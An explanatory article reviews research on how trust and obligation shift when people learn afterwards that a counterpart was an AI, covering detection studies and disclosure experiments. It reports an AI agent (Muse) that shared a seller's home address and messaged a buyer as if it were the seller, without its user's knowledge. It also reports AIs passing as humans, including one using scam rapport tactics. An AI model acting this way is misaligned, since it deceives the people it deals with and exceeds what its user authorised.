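# How people change their trust and sense of obligation on learning that a counterpart was an AI

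## What does it mean to learn afterwards that a counterpart was an AI?

People now chat, trade and correspond with AI systems they take for human, and some learn the truth only later. This happened to a buyer named Usman in Toronto in September 2026. He asked on Facebook Marketplace whether a computer keyboard was still for sale and got an immediate yes. He agreed a price, received an address, and a few hours later stood outside an apartment building with his wife and daughter. He texted that he had arrived and got the reply "yep I'm here!", but nobody came out, and he gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology saying the seller had "got tied up".

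These messages all came from Muse, an AI agent that Meta had released days earlier. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or making purchases, on someone's behalf. The seller, a consumer tech reviewer named Matt Robb, was the represented person (the user for whom the agent acts), and he did not know that Usman existed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, Usman thought he was talking to Robb until about 24 hours later, when Robb wrote to him for the first time and explained. Constantin reported in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (2026) that Meta responded by saying Muse usually asks for permission. Sataua wrote in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026) that the two men eventually made amends.

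Usman's counterpart, the other party in the exchange, had turned out to be an AI. Upfront disclosure would have meant telling him so before or as the exchange began. What he got was retroactive disclosure: news of the AI after he had already interacted, judged, agreed or formed an attachment. (There is also disclosure on request, where an AI system says that it is an AI when someone asks. Usman had no reason to ask.)

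Robb broke the news himself. In cases of exposure, someone other than the party that used the AI reveals it afterwards. This happened on a large scale in April 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the forum's moderators told members that University of Zurich researchers had been posting unauthorized AI-generated comments there to study whether AI could change their views.

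*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as "a willingness to be vulnerable" to someone whom one cannot monitor. Trust has a behavioural side (Usman made the trip) and a subjective side (how reliable he thought the seller was), and researchers measure the two separately. Betrayal is the feeling that someone one relied on has broken faith, as distinct from disappointment with a result. A forgetful human seller would have left Usman just as disappointed. It is harder to say whether he had grounds to feel betrayed, since the obvious person to blame knew as little as he did.

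Obligation here means feeling that one owes the counterpart something, such as keeping an appointment, returning a favour or dividing money fairly, whether or not law or ethics requires it. People can trust a counterpart without feeling obliged to it. Zhou and colleagues pooled 146 studies that compared people's responses to human partners and to artificial partners of matched performance. They found no significant difference in trust, though the evidence that subjective trust was equal was ambiguous. People did behave less generously towards the artificial partners and showed less moral engagement, a category that includes guilt. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) suggest, as a question for research, that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. If they are right, a person could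 still rely on a counterpart after learning it was an AI, yet feel free to back out of a deal with it.

### What the AI was doing

What people discover depends on the role the AI played. Sometimes the AI is the counterpart, with no person behind it for the other side to get to know. When a member of r/ChangeMyView argued with one of the Zurich comments, no person was arguing back, and nobody had lived any life story or felt any sympathy that those comments expressed.

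In other cases the AI acts for a person, as Muse did. There was a real seller with a real keyboard, and someone who could be held to the bargain or apologise for it. Discovering the AI then raises questions about what the person it represented had authorised, what he knew, and why he did not write himself. These questions arise even when nobody hides anything. Kim Da-un (김, 2026), in *회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다* ("Something that isn't human phoned the company"), described a Korean recruiter who took a call from a voice that immediately introduced itself as a job applicant's AI assistant and asked to move an interview. The recruiter resented the call despite this disclosure, and wrote that an applicant who could not be bothered to phone in person had made a bad impression before the interview. Commenters were split, and some argued that the applicant was simply good at using AI.

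Sometimes people learn that their counterpart was a person who had used AI to help write or create something. The doubt is then about how much of the wit, effort or feeling was that person's own. Dating is a common setting for this. A survey by the dating company Match and researchers at the Kinsey Institute, reported by Scientific American, found that 26 percent of single people in the US use AI to enhance their dating. In a 2025 study by the security company Norton, six in ten users of dating apps believed they had come across at least one conversation written by AI, though few can have known for certain.

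### Whether people can tell

People learn afterwards that a counterpart was an AI only if they didn't notice at the time, and in text they often don't. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the Turing test in which a judge chats with a human and an AI at once and must then pick the human. Guessing would be right half the time. As Dolan reported in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026), judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of five-minute games. Longer conversations helped only somewhat. In 15-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time.

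The models reached those rates when researchers told them to play an introverted young person familiar with internet slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36 percent, which suggests that people recognize a model more often when it writes in its default manner. But Jones calls such prompting "relatively easy" in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, so the need for it is a weak safeguard against anyone who wants to deceive.

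Using a less widely spoken language didn't help judges identify the AI either. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected Finnish language and culture to trip the model up, but over 36 games the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. Even friends may struggle to tell a person from an AI imitation. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues built a system on ten years of one author's private messages and had 20 of that author's friends and colleagues chat with the author and the system together. They identified the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that result is consistent with guessing, but also with a true success rate of around 80 percent. The game set a topic for discussion, partly to keep players from identifying the author by asking about something like a birthday present, which a suspicious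 friend could do in ordinary life.

Results for voices are more mixed. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected 35,532 judgments of short recordings from 1,768 people in an online game. Players recognised 71.2 percent of the fake clips, but only 61.3 percent of those made with commercial voice software, the easiest kind for a business or fraudster to get. They also mistook more than a third of the genuine recordings for fakes. In a 2025 experiment covered in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners were correct about 60 percent of the time. Average accuracy was below chance in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls.

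AI speech is harder to pass off as human in a conversation than in a clip. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played people recorded dialogues between a human and one of nine speech systems. Listeners took the systems for human 7 to 31 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for real people speaking English. What the systems said made sense, but their rhythm, stress and emotional tone revealed that they were machines. The results run only to September 2025, and speech systems have had more than a year to improve since then.

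Everyone in these tests had to spot a fake. In most of them the fake was an AI, and in the game that Wellyanto and colleagues ran, it was whoever was impersonating the author. Usman, however, was buying a keyboard. The messages came from Robb's own account and were only a few words each, so Usman had little style to inspect and nothing prompted him to inspect it. Detection rates from such games probably overstate how well people spot fakes in daily life.

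### Two penalties

When people think less of a counterpart after learning that it was an AI, they may be objecting to the AI or to having found out late. We can separate the two by subtracting average ratings. Suppose people rate a counterpart on a scale where higher is better, such as trust from 1 to 7, and the counterpart behaves the same way in every case. Let H be the average rating when no AI is involved, U the average when people learn of the AI upfront, and L the average when they learn of it afterwards.

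- AI penalty = H − U
- Concealment penalty = U − L
- Both together = (H − U) + (U − L) = H − L

The AI penalty is how much worse people rate or treat a counterpart openly presented as AI than one presented as human. The concealment penalty is the further loss when they find out afterwards instead of at the start. With invented ratings of H = 6.0, U = 5.2 and L = 4.6, the AI penalty is 0.8, the concealment penalty is 0.6, and the total is 1.4. A company in this made-up example that moved from late to upfront disclosure would win back 0.6 points. The other 0.8 is the price of using an AI at all. (For an outcome where higher is worse, such as anger, the subtractions run the other way round.)

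Either penalty can be zero or negative. If L were 5.5 instead (also an invented number), the concealment penalty would be −0.3, meaning that people who found out late would rate the counterpart higher than people who had known all along, perhaps because their good first impression lasted. A firm that cared only about ratings would then have a reason to conceal the AI.

U − L also includes more than resentment at having been fooled, because people who know from the first message that they are talking to an AI may confide less or put in less effort, and so end up rating a different conversation. With a fixed text, such as a poem, the words stay the same, though people may read them differently.

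### What each kind of study can show

In most experiments, researchers randomly assign participants to be told in advance that their partner is either a human or an AI, and keep the partner's behaviour the same. Any difference between the groups can therefore be attributed to the label, and it estimates H − U. These experiments cannot estimate L, because no participant learns afterwards that their partner was an AI.

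A stronger design varies a partner's true identity and stated identity independently. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and others that used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Participants played with a human or a bot and received true or false information about which it was. The bots were better than humans at drawing out cooperation, but lost that advantage when participants knew they were bots. Comparing only correctly labeled humans and bots might have found no difference, because the label's negative effect would have offset the bots' better play.

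To estimate the concealment penalty directly, researchers have to randomise whether participants learn of the AI at the start or at the end. A further group with a human counterpart supplies H. This is the cleanest design, but it is awkward to run because the late group must really be deceived. That limits how much researchers can ethically put at stake and for how long, although one study on WhatsApp lasted a week. The timing of the measurement also matters, because the upfront group has had the whole conversation to get used to the idea, while the late group may have had a minute. A second measurement some days later would help to distinguish a lasting loss from a passing shock.

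Before-and-after studies ask the same person to rate a counterpart or a piece of work just before and just after learning that AI was involved, as one study of AI-written texts did. The change in that person's rating is the reveal effect. The design is efficient because each participant serves as their own comparison. But someone who suspects nothing gives a first rating close to H and a second rating of L, so the drop approximates H − L, which combines the penalty for AI involvement with the penalty for concealment. In the invented example, the drop would be 1.4 whether U was 5.9, so that nearly all of the loss came from the concealment, or 4.7, so that nearly all of it came from the AI. Upfront disclosure would prevent most of the loss in the first case and almost none in the second. If participants already half suspect an AI, the first rating starts out lower and the drop shrinks.

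Another weakness of the reveal effect is that participants who answer the same question before and after learning one new fact can easily guess that the fact should matter, and may change their answers to match. Some will instead keep their first answer to seem consistent. A control group that rates twice and learns in between that the author was human would show how much ratings change anyway. But it wouldn't rule out guessing about AI in particular, or separate the two penalties. Asking each person only once, in randomly assigned groups, deals better with both problems.

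Some evidence comes from debriefings. Researchers let people believe that a partner is human, then tell them the truth at the end and record their reactions. Because the deception and the discovery are real, these accounts are useful for learning what people object to in their own words. Usually no comparison group learned at the start, so U cannot be determined from these accounts. Volunteers also know they are in a study, and may forgive researchers for a deception that they would not forgive in a seller or a date. The Reddit users had not volunteered, and their complaints mix objections to the AI with objections to the lack of consent.

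Imagined scenarios are the cheapest way to study these reactions. Participants read that they have, for instance, fallen for someone online and then learned that an AI wrote the messages, and they report how they would feel. Researchers can randomise every detail, including the timing, and can ask about romances and contracts that no ethics board would let them stage. The answers are good evidence of what people think is acceptable but weaker evidence of what they would do, because participants learn about the AI within a paragraph and have never acted on the belief that the counterpart was human.

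## Do people object to the AI or to the concealment?

An early test used sales calls, where a company can choose when a bot identifies itself and then count what customers buy. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company were randomly assigned a call from a human or a chatbot. According to Leeuwis, in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*, these customers had good credit and had kept up their repayments for 11 months of a 12-month loan. The caller offered them a renewal on special terms, valid for 24 hours. The bot had a female voice and was trained on recordings from the company's call centre, and 97 percent of customers did not realise it was a machine.

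Two of the six groups got human callers, either from the best-performing fifth of the staff or from the worst. The other four got the bot, which identified itself at the start of the call, at the end, after the customer had decided, or never.

When the bot never identified itself, it sold as well as the proficient staff and four times as well as the inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by about 80 percent. According to Leeuwis, more than 56 percent of customers hung up, but that explains only part of the fall. If the remaining 44 percent had bought at the usual rate, purchases would have dropped by only 56 percent. Instead, the people who stayed on the line bought a little under half as often as customers who had heard no disclosure.

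The company had not deceived the customers who learned at the start that the caller was a bot, so their objection was to the AI. Luo and colleagues found that these customers were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same bot made the same highly structured call. The size of the effect reflects when the study was done, because customers who already had experience with AI reacted less badly, and far more people have such experience now than in 2019.

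Disclosure reduced sales less when it came late. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, lists disclosure after the purchase among the timings that the researchers tried, and Leeuwis reports that sales then held up almost as well as with proficient staff. Leeuwis advises marketers to wait until the customer has decided. But these customers agreed to buy while they still believed the caller was human. The disclosure came too late to affect purchases, which were all the company counted, so sales in this group were bound to be close to those in the group that was never told. In the terms of the previous section, the purchase reflects H, people's judgment when they think no AI is involved. Their judgment after finding out, L, would have shown up later, in cancellations, complaints or a refusal to take the next call.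 Customers who learned at the end of the call bought less than those who learned after deciding, perhaps because some of them hadn't decided yet.

There is also some reason to doubt that customers stop caring once they have paid. Zhang, Zhu and Ma (2025), in *Who's Handling My Business?*, found that identifying a customer service chatbot as an AI made it seem less trustworthy, and that the loss was greater when the bot was dealing with customers after a purchase than before one. (They varied the stage at which the bot was serving people, which is a different thing from breaking the news late.)

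*Machines vs. Humans* reports the most dramatic result of its kind, and a later field experiment found a much smaller loss. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes how a truck-sharing platform had a voice chatbot call 11,000 truck drivers as a dispatcher. When the bot disclosed at the start that it was a bot, drivers were around 11 percent less likely to respond. Responding to a dispatcher is a smaller step than renewing a loan, and drivers looking for work have more reason than borrowers to put up with a bot. Like the 80 percent figure, the 11 percent measures the effect of upfront disclosure compared with silence. The experiment did not include drivers who found out afterwards.

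### Health posts and news stories

In December 2024, Long, Oyewole and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,500 US adults, including people who found out afterwards (*The Disclosure Dilemma*). Each participant saw four real Instagram posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had used AI to make the posts, and only the labels varied.

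One group saw the posts with no mention of AI, and another saw a badge and caption denying that AI was involved. A third group saw a label saying that AI had edited the post, and a fourth saw one saying that AI had generated it. The fifth group saw the posts without any label and then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI to make posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. Participants rated each post as they saw it and rated the CDC at the end, so the fifth group rated the posts before reading the news and rated the CDC afterward.

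Participants who heard nothing about AI, or who read the denial, rated the CDC's trustworthiness at an average of 5.62 out of 7. An upfront AI label lowered this by a negligible 0.01, while learning about the AI afterward lowered it by 0.51. The AI itself therefore accounts for 0.01 of the drop and the concealment for 0.50, which is about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread).

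Long and colleagues also report that disclosure overall lowered trustworthiness by 0.18, but nearly all of that drop came from the group that learned late. The changes were −0.01 for each of the two upfront labels and −0.51 for late disclosure, which average to −0.18. The reported drop of 0.19 in the CDC's perceived expertise pools the groups in the same way, so it could also come mainly from the people who learned late.

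Upfront labels lowered the posts' credibility by 0.18 from an average of 6.19, and participants learned slightly less from labeled posts. In Long and colleagues' model, labels reduced the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) by 17 percent. Because participants got 6.32 of 8 questions right on average, that amounts to about a quarter of one question. Long and colleagues overstate the loss by describing it as 17 percent less information retained. An agency therefore loses a little of each post's effect by labeling it, but risks a larger loss of trust in the agency if it hides its AI use.

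The late group learned from the press that AI was involved and that the CDC had chosen to keep quiet about it. They also learned of a general practice, whereas the people who saw a label knew only about the four posts in front of them. Long and colleagues say on a poster about the experiment that participants were told the CDC had been "caught". So the 0.50 measures the loss from being caught hiding AI use. An agency that voluntarily disclosed it late might lose less, and the experiment could have measured the difference by adding a group that heard the news from the CDC itself.

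Long (2025), in *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, ran a similar experiment with 997 people. Some saw news stories credited to an AI alone or to an AI working with a human. Neither byline made a significant difference to how credible, readable or useful people found the story, compared with a human byline. When people learned late that someone had concealed the AI use, they rated both the story and its source as less credible. Long presented these results as preliminary and concluded that transparency matters more to audiences than the use of AI.

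Other research on news conflicts with the findings on bylines. *Feeling iffy about generative AI*, for example, reports that every kind of AI disclosure by journalists had negative effects, although these varied with readers' political position and with what they knew and thought about AI. Both of Long's experiments found a loss from late disclosure. Whether news readers also punish AI use that a journalist admits from the start seems to depend on the reader.

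### An insurer that says one thing and does another

In an experiment about health insurance, the AI itself accounted for a larger share of the objection. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, asked 401 Americans to imagine shopping for health insurance and finding a company that claimed either that it used AI in its services or that it did not. Participants then imagined that they fell ill a few months later and that the insurer covered most of the costs, but less than they had expected. Finally, they learned either that the company had used AI to calculate the coverage or that it had not.

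The four versions cover every combination of what the company said and what it did, and about 100 people read each one. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements such as "I felt cheated" and "I felt lied to", and the average is the betrayal score. They also rated the company and their likelihood of renewing, both on the same 7-point scale.

| | Says no AI, uses none | Says AI, uses it | Says AI, uses none | Says no AI, uses it |
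|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | 4.37 | 5.06 | 5.20 | 5.51 |
| Attitude to the insurer | 3.39 | 2.49 | 2.44 | 2.12 |
| Likelihood of renewing | 3.06 | 2.04 | 2.22 | 1.95 |

Customers' sense of betrayal was 1.14 higher when the insurer falsely said it used no AI than when it said so truthfully. It was 0.69 higher when the insurer disclosed that it used AI, so AI use accounts for about 60 percent of the increase and concealment for the remaining 0.45. AI use accounts for a larger share of the drops in the other two measures, 0.90 of 1.27 for attitude and 1.02 of 1.11 for likelihood of renewing. Customers in this scenario were nearly as ready to leave an insurer that disclosed its use of AI as one that concealed it.

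Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla did not test whether the 0.45 difference could be due to chance. They compared the insurer that hid its AI with the one that truthfully had none, so their test combined the penalty for using AI with the penalty for hiding it. But their published averages and standard deviations imply a t-statistic of about 2.4 for the 0.45 difference, above the conventional significance threshold of about 2. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Concealment probably added to the sense of betrayal, but the amount could be anywhere from slight to larger than the AI penalty.

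The betrayal score was 4.37, already above the midpoint of the scale, even when the insurer had neither used AI nor lied. In every version, the insurer had just paid a sick customer less than the customer hoped for. A customer might well feel cheated by that, so the score includes disappointment with the payout as well as a sense of broken trust. The payout was equally disappointing in all four versions, so it shouldn't by itself create differences between them, but it does leave less room at the top of the scale for other effects to register.

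The false boast makes the 0.69 harder to interpret. When the company advertised AI but did not use it to calculate the coverage, betrayal averaged 5.20, about the same as when it advertised AI and did use it. Dislike of having a machine decide one's coverage cannot explain that score. Perhaps people expect better service from a company that advertises AI, and so resent a poor payout more. Or the lie may have upset people in one version about as much as the use of AI did in the other. If the advertising increased the sense of betrayal, part of the 0.69 is a reaction to what the company said about AI, and a company that used AI without promoting it might provoke less anger.

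Concealment in this experiment also meant a flat denial, whereas many people who hide their use of AI just don't mention it. A denial seems especially likely to make people agree that they "felt lied to" once they learn the truth. The CDC experiment can't show this, because nobody who read the denial learned that it was false. The posts were no more credible with the denial than with silence.

The CDC and the insurer also used AI very differently. Readers of a post about strep throat lose nothing if an AI wrote it, provided the advice is sound. The insurer's customers learned that an AI had calculated how much of their medical bill they would have to pay. People might reasonably mind the AI more when it decides something about them, but neither experiment compared the two uses directly.

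These differences matter to anyone tempted to hide AI use. Suppose a firm cares only about its average rating and ignores both honesty and the law. Disclosing upfront costs it H − U for certain. Hiding costs nothing if nobody finds out, and H − L if somebody does. On average, then, hiding is the worse choice once the chance of discovery exceeds

(H − U) / (H − L).

For the CDC's trustworthiness, the break-even chance of discovery is 0.01 / 0.51, or 2 percent, so almost any risk of discovery makes concealment worse than disclosure, at least for the agency's own reputation. For the insurer, it is 0.69 / 1.14, or 61 percent, on the betrayal score and 92 percent on renewals. An insurer thinking only about renewals would have to be almost sure of getting caught for disclosure to be the better choice. The exact numbers come from imaginary customers and shouldn't carry much weight, but the more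 people dislike the AI itself, the less a firm gains by being honest about it.

### Who breaks the news

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants on how admitting to AI use at work affects trust. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that trust fell every time. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less on learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. Trust also fell among participants who often used AI themselves.

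Schilke told Ober that trust drops further when somebody else reveals the AI use, for instance by running the work through an AI detector, than when the user discloses it. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), the two researchers conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. They add that the threat of exposure could persuade people to obey a workplace disclosure rule if the employer enforces it strictly.

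A worker who admits to using AI differs in two ways from one whose colleague exposes them. The exposed worker kept quiet, and someone else revealed the AI use. To find out whether it matters who reveals it, researchers need to keep the information the same and change only the person who delivers it.

Research unrelated to AI has compared disclosing bad news about oneself with having someone else reveal it. *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) reports three experiments in which people learned something negative about a company, either from the company or from a third party. They found the company more trustworthy and were more inclined to choose it when it told them itself. The experiments built on earlier mock trials in which a defendant's lawyer sometimes revealed damaging evidence before the prosecution could, a tactic called stealing thunder. Defendants could do better with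 jurors this way. So people who get caught using AI may lose trust for the same reason anyone does when bad news about them comes from someone else.

*How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026), a small pilot study, has begun to test this for AI. It gave 60 people a scenario in which they learned afterwards that AI was involved, either from the platform or from other users. Those who heard it from other users reported a greater loss of trust and a stronger sense of betrayal. Both groups found out late, so lateness alone can't explain the difference. But with about 30 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations or more, and estimates from samples this small often shrink in replications. For now, the main reason to take the result seriously is that it fits the older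 research on companies and defendants.

Nearly all of these participants come from a few rich countries. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026), a study of Denmark and Romania, points out that Schilke and Reimann's experiments and similar ones on news and advertising used American, Dutch and British samples. It also notes that disclosing AI use in advertising had both positive and negative effects.

### How the disclosure is worded

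The evidence is mixed on whether softer wording reduces the harm of disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people were told that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed what it produced. In the CDC experiment, "edited by AI" did no better than "generated by AI", and if anything did slightly worse. However, Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes a study in which people judged messages labelled "AI-generated" to be less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced".

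The results may be mixed partly because a label of only a word or two leaves readers to guess how much the AI did. Long and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi, who found that most people took an AI label on a news headline to mean that the AI had done everything. The negative effect disappeared when Altay and Gilardi defined the label as covering only limited help, such as improving clarity. Long and colleagues suspect that organisations need such explanations to reassure people, but doubt that one would fit on a social media post.

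However, more detail does not always reassure people. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news stories with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and their trust fell only with the detailed version. A longer notice may reassure readers when it tells them the AI did less than they assumed, but lower their trust when it lists uses they would not have thought of. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the two findings.

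*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three labels on a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. A plain AI label made no measurable difference to how people saw the system. Labels that warned of sycophancy lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the kind of trust. Participants were answering questions about an AI system, so they probably learned little from the plain label. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who believe they are talking to a human.

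A voice bot's manner of speaking can make up for some of the loss. In the freight experiment, the researchers added interjections and filler words to the dispatcher bot's speech. Drivers became 5.6 percent more likely to respond and 10.1 percent more likely to say they would accept an order, and conversations ran about 25 percent longer. These additions still improved results when the bot disclosed what it was. Saying "um" can help an undisclosed bot pass for human, but it doesn't mislead anyone about what the bot is once it has identified itself as a machine. But Zhang and colleagues found that disclosure did more damage when a customer service bot gave less formal replies.

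### Why people mind

One of several explanations researchers have proposed for these losses is that the discovery breaks an expectation. According to expectancy violation theory, people react well or badly to a counterpart's unexpected behavior depending on whether they welcome the surprise. Long and colleagues considered whether a well-made health post might impress people more because an AI wrote it, but found no such effect. The insurance experiment also suggests that surprise alone does little. Customers who expected AI and learned that there was none had their expectations broken too, but their betrayal score was only 0.14 higher than that of customers who expected AI and got it, a difference that could easily be chance.

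Another explanation is that people who find out late also learn that somebody kept the truth from them, and may conclude that this person or organization lacks integrity. That would explain why the CDC lost nothing when it labelled its posts but lost half a point when it was caught. It would also explain why exposure does more harm than a confession, since confessing is some evidence of honesty. Choi and Zo combine this explanation with the previous one, proposing that when other users reveal the AI, people attribute the silence to a lack of integrity, which makes the broken expectation worse, reduces trust in the platform and leads people to speak badly of it.

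The false boast also fits this explanation poorly, because it was a lie but did the insurer no significant further harm. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla suggest that people are used to companies exaggerating their use of AI and attribute it to competition, but suspect that a company that denies using AI is hiding something. On this view, people care more about why someone made a statement than about whether it was false. The experiment included no question about the insurer's reasons, so this remains an interpretation.

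Neither explanation accounts for the loss of trust when people are honest about using AI from the start, as they were in most of Schilke and Reimann's experiments. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann propose an explanation based on legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper for the situation. They argue that when a person admits to using AI, others first notice that this is not how people normally do the job, then begin to doubt the person's commitment to the work and the authenticity of the result.

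To see how people describe such doubts, the two researchers asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says she uses ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. The 76 who had concerns wrote that the practice was unusual, that she was "taking the easy route", or that relying on AI for something so human could seem insincere. The questions had already defined each type of concern, so we can't tell from their answers which worries people would raise unprompted.

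In a second study, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their coworkers. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. They trusted him less than the others did, with an average of 2.38 against 2.81, and thought him less typical, less committed and less authentic. In the statistical analysis, those three judgments accounted for the lower trust. But Schilke and Reimann measured the judgments without varying them experimentally, and they acknowledge that the causal order is unproven. Many people would also expect a manager to write a dismissal in his own words, so the loss of trust may be smaller for routine letters.

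Both studies either compared people who admitted using AI with people who said nothing, or looked only at people who admitted it, so they can help explain the AI penalty but not the extra loss from being found out. Legitimacy and integrity may each explain a different part of the total loss.

If people penalize AI use and concealment separately, the two penalties could change in different ways over time. Schilke and Reimann expect that as AI becomes a normal way to work, people will stop noticing it as odd, and the doubts this raises will fade. The concealment penalty need not fade too. If everyone uses AI openly, a person who hides it may look more suspicious, as Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla's argument implies. Or people may stop expecting anyone to mention AI use, and then silence would no longer count as hiding it. Long and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, so their results don't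 show which will happen, or even whether the half point that the CDC lost would have lasted a week.

The explanations also differ about someone like Matt Robb, the keyboard seller who did not know what Muse was telling his buyer. If people object because of integrity, Robb lost little by explaining, since he had hidden nothing. But if they object because of legitimacy, the buyer could accept this and still think a seller should answer his own messages. The people and organisations in these experiments all seem to have known they were using AI, so the experiments cannot show which reaction is more common.

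## What happens to closeness and trust when a conversation partner turns out to be an AI?

Participants in the experiments described so far read health posts, imagined an insurer or took a sales call, and none of them had grown fond of the counterpart. Friendship differs because people tell a friend things they wouldn't tell a call centre, and they may value the friend more than anything the friend says. To study how the discovery affects closeness, researchers have to let people get to know an AI they believe is human and then tell them it is an AI.

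### A week on WhatsApp

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could build the friendship in romance-baiting, a fraud in which a scammer befriends someone by text over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake investment. The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly from around the lead author's university, and told them that the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer had two partners to text for at least 15 minutes a day. One was a person from the university whom the researchers had trained for six hours in scammers' methods. The other was an AI, which the volunteers did not know. Both partners worked from similar plans for building rapport and kept the conversation platonic.

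Twenty-two volunteers finished the week and ten dropped out. The researchers attributed the dropouts to lack of time or interest, so the results may be missing people who found the chats dull.

Participants then rated how much they trusted each partner, still believing that both were human. On average, they rated the AI 3.78 out of 5 and the human 3.31, according to *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). If people trusted the two equally, a gap this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, which covers whether participants could confide in a partner and whether they worried that the partner would use their vulnerabilities against them. The lead was smaller on reliability, such as keeping a promise, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.076).

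On the last day, each partner also asked the participant to install a harmless app. Gressel and colleagues report that 46 percent (ten people) did so for the AI and 18 percent (four people) for the human. This result is less certain than the one on trust. Everyone received both requests, so the test depends on how many people agreed to one and refused the other. With numbers this small, an exact test would reach the usual significance threshold only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, and we can't tell from the percentages whether they did. The requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity app.

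Both trust scores are of the H kind in the notation used earlier. They show how much people can trust an AI when they don't know it is one, and so how much trust they could lose on finding out. None of these figures measures the effect of discovery.

Participants then read a message explaining that the research was about scams and that one of their partners had been an AI designed to build trust. They rated separately how much they agreed that they were surprised and that knowing about the AI would have changed their responses. Gressel and colleagues don't report either result. They also didn't ask participants to rate their trust again, so the study can't show how the reveal changed it.

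The remaining evidence is what participants said. Gressel told Greenberg that many reacted with shock or even denial, and that some were "just blown away". One participant had briefly suspected an AI because the replies were so caring, but had asked about it and believed the denial. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," this person wrote afterwards. That sounds more like loss than anger at being tricked, and the participant still used the word "friend" after learning the truth. But Gressel and colleagues quote the comment to show how convincing the AI was, and a few selected comments cannot show how common such feelings were or whether they lasted.

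The human partner and the AI both followed a plan for showing warmth that the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. The study could have revealed more about betrayal if participants had learned this, and that one partner was an AI, and then rated both again. The fall in trust in the human would have shown how much people mind scripted friendliness, and any further fall for the AI would have shown how much they mind that the friend wasn't a person.

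### Was it obvious all along?

Only one participant realized during the week that a partner was an AI, but when the researchers said that one of the two partners was, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning the outcome. On this account, participants had noticed oddities and explained them away, then saw them as obvious signs once they knew a partner was an AI. Gressel compares them to fraud victims, who often see the warning signs only after they learn of the fraud.

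A simpler explanation is that the message made the AI much easier to identify, even for participants whose memories had not changed. During the week, participants had to consider unprompted that a partner might be an AI, and judge this more likely than the partner being a slightly odd person. After the message, they knew that exactly one of two familiar partners was an AI and only had to say which.

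Signal detection theory, a standard model of such judgments, shows how much easier this is. Suppose that each partner seems machine-like to some degree, that these impressions follow a bell curve, and that AIs score *d* standard deviations higher than humans on average. A person who knows that one of two partners is an AI picks the one with the higher score, and is right with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Getting 20 out of 22 right implies a *d* of about 1.9.

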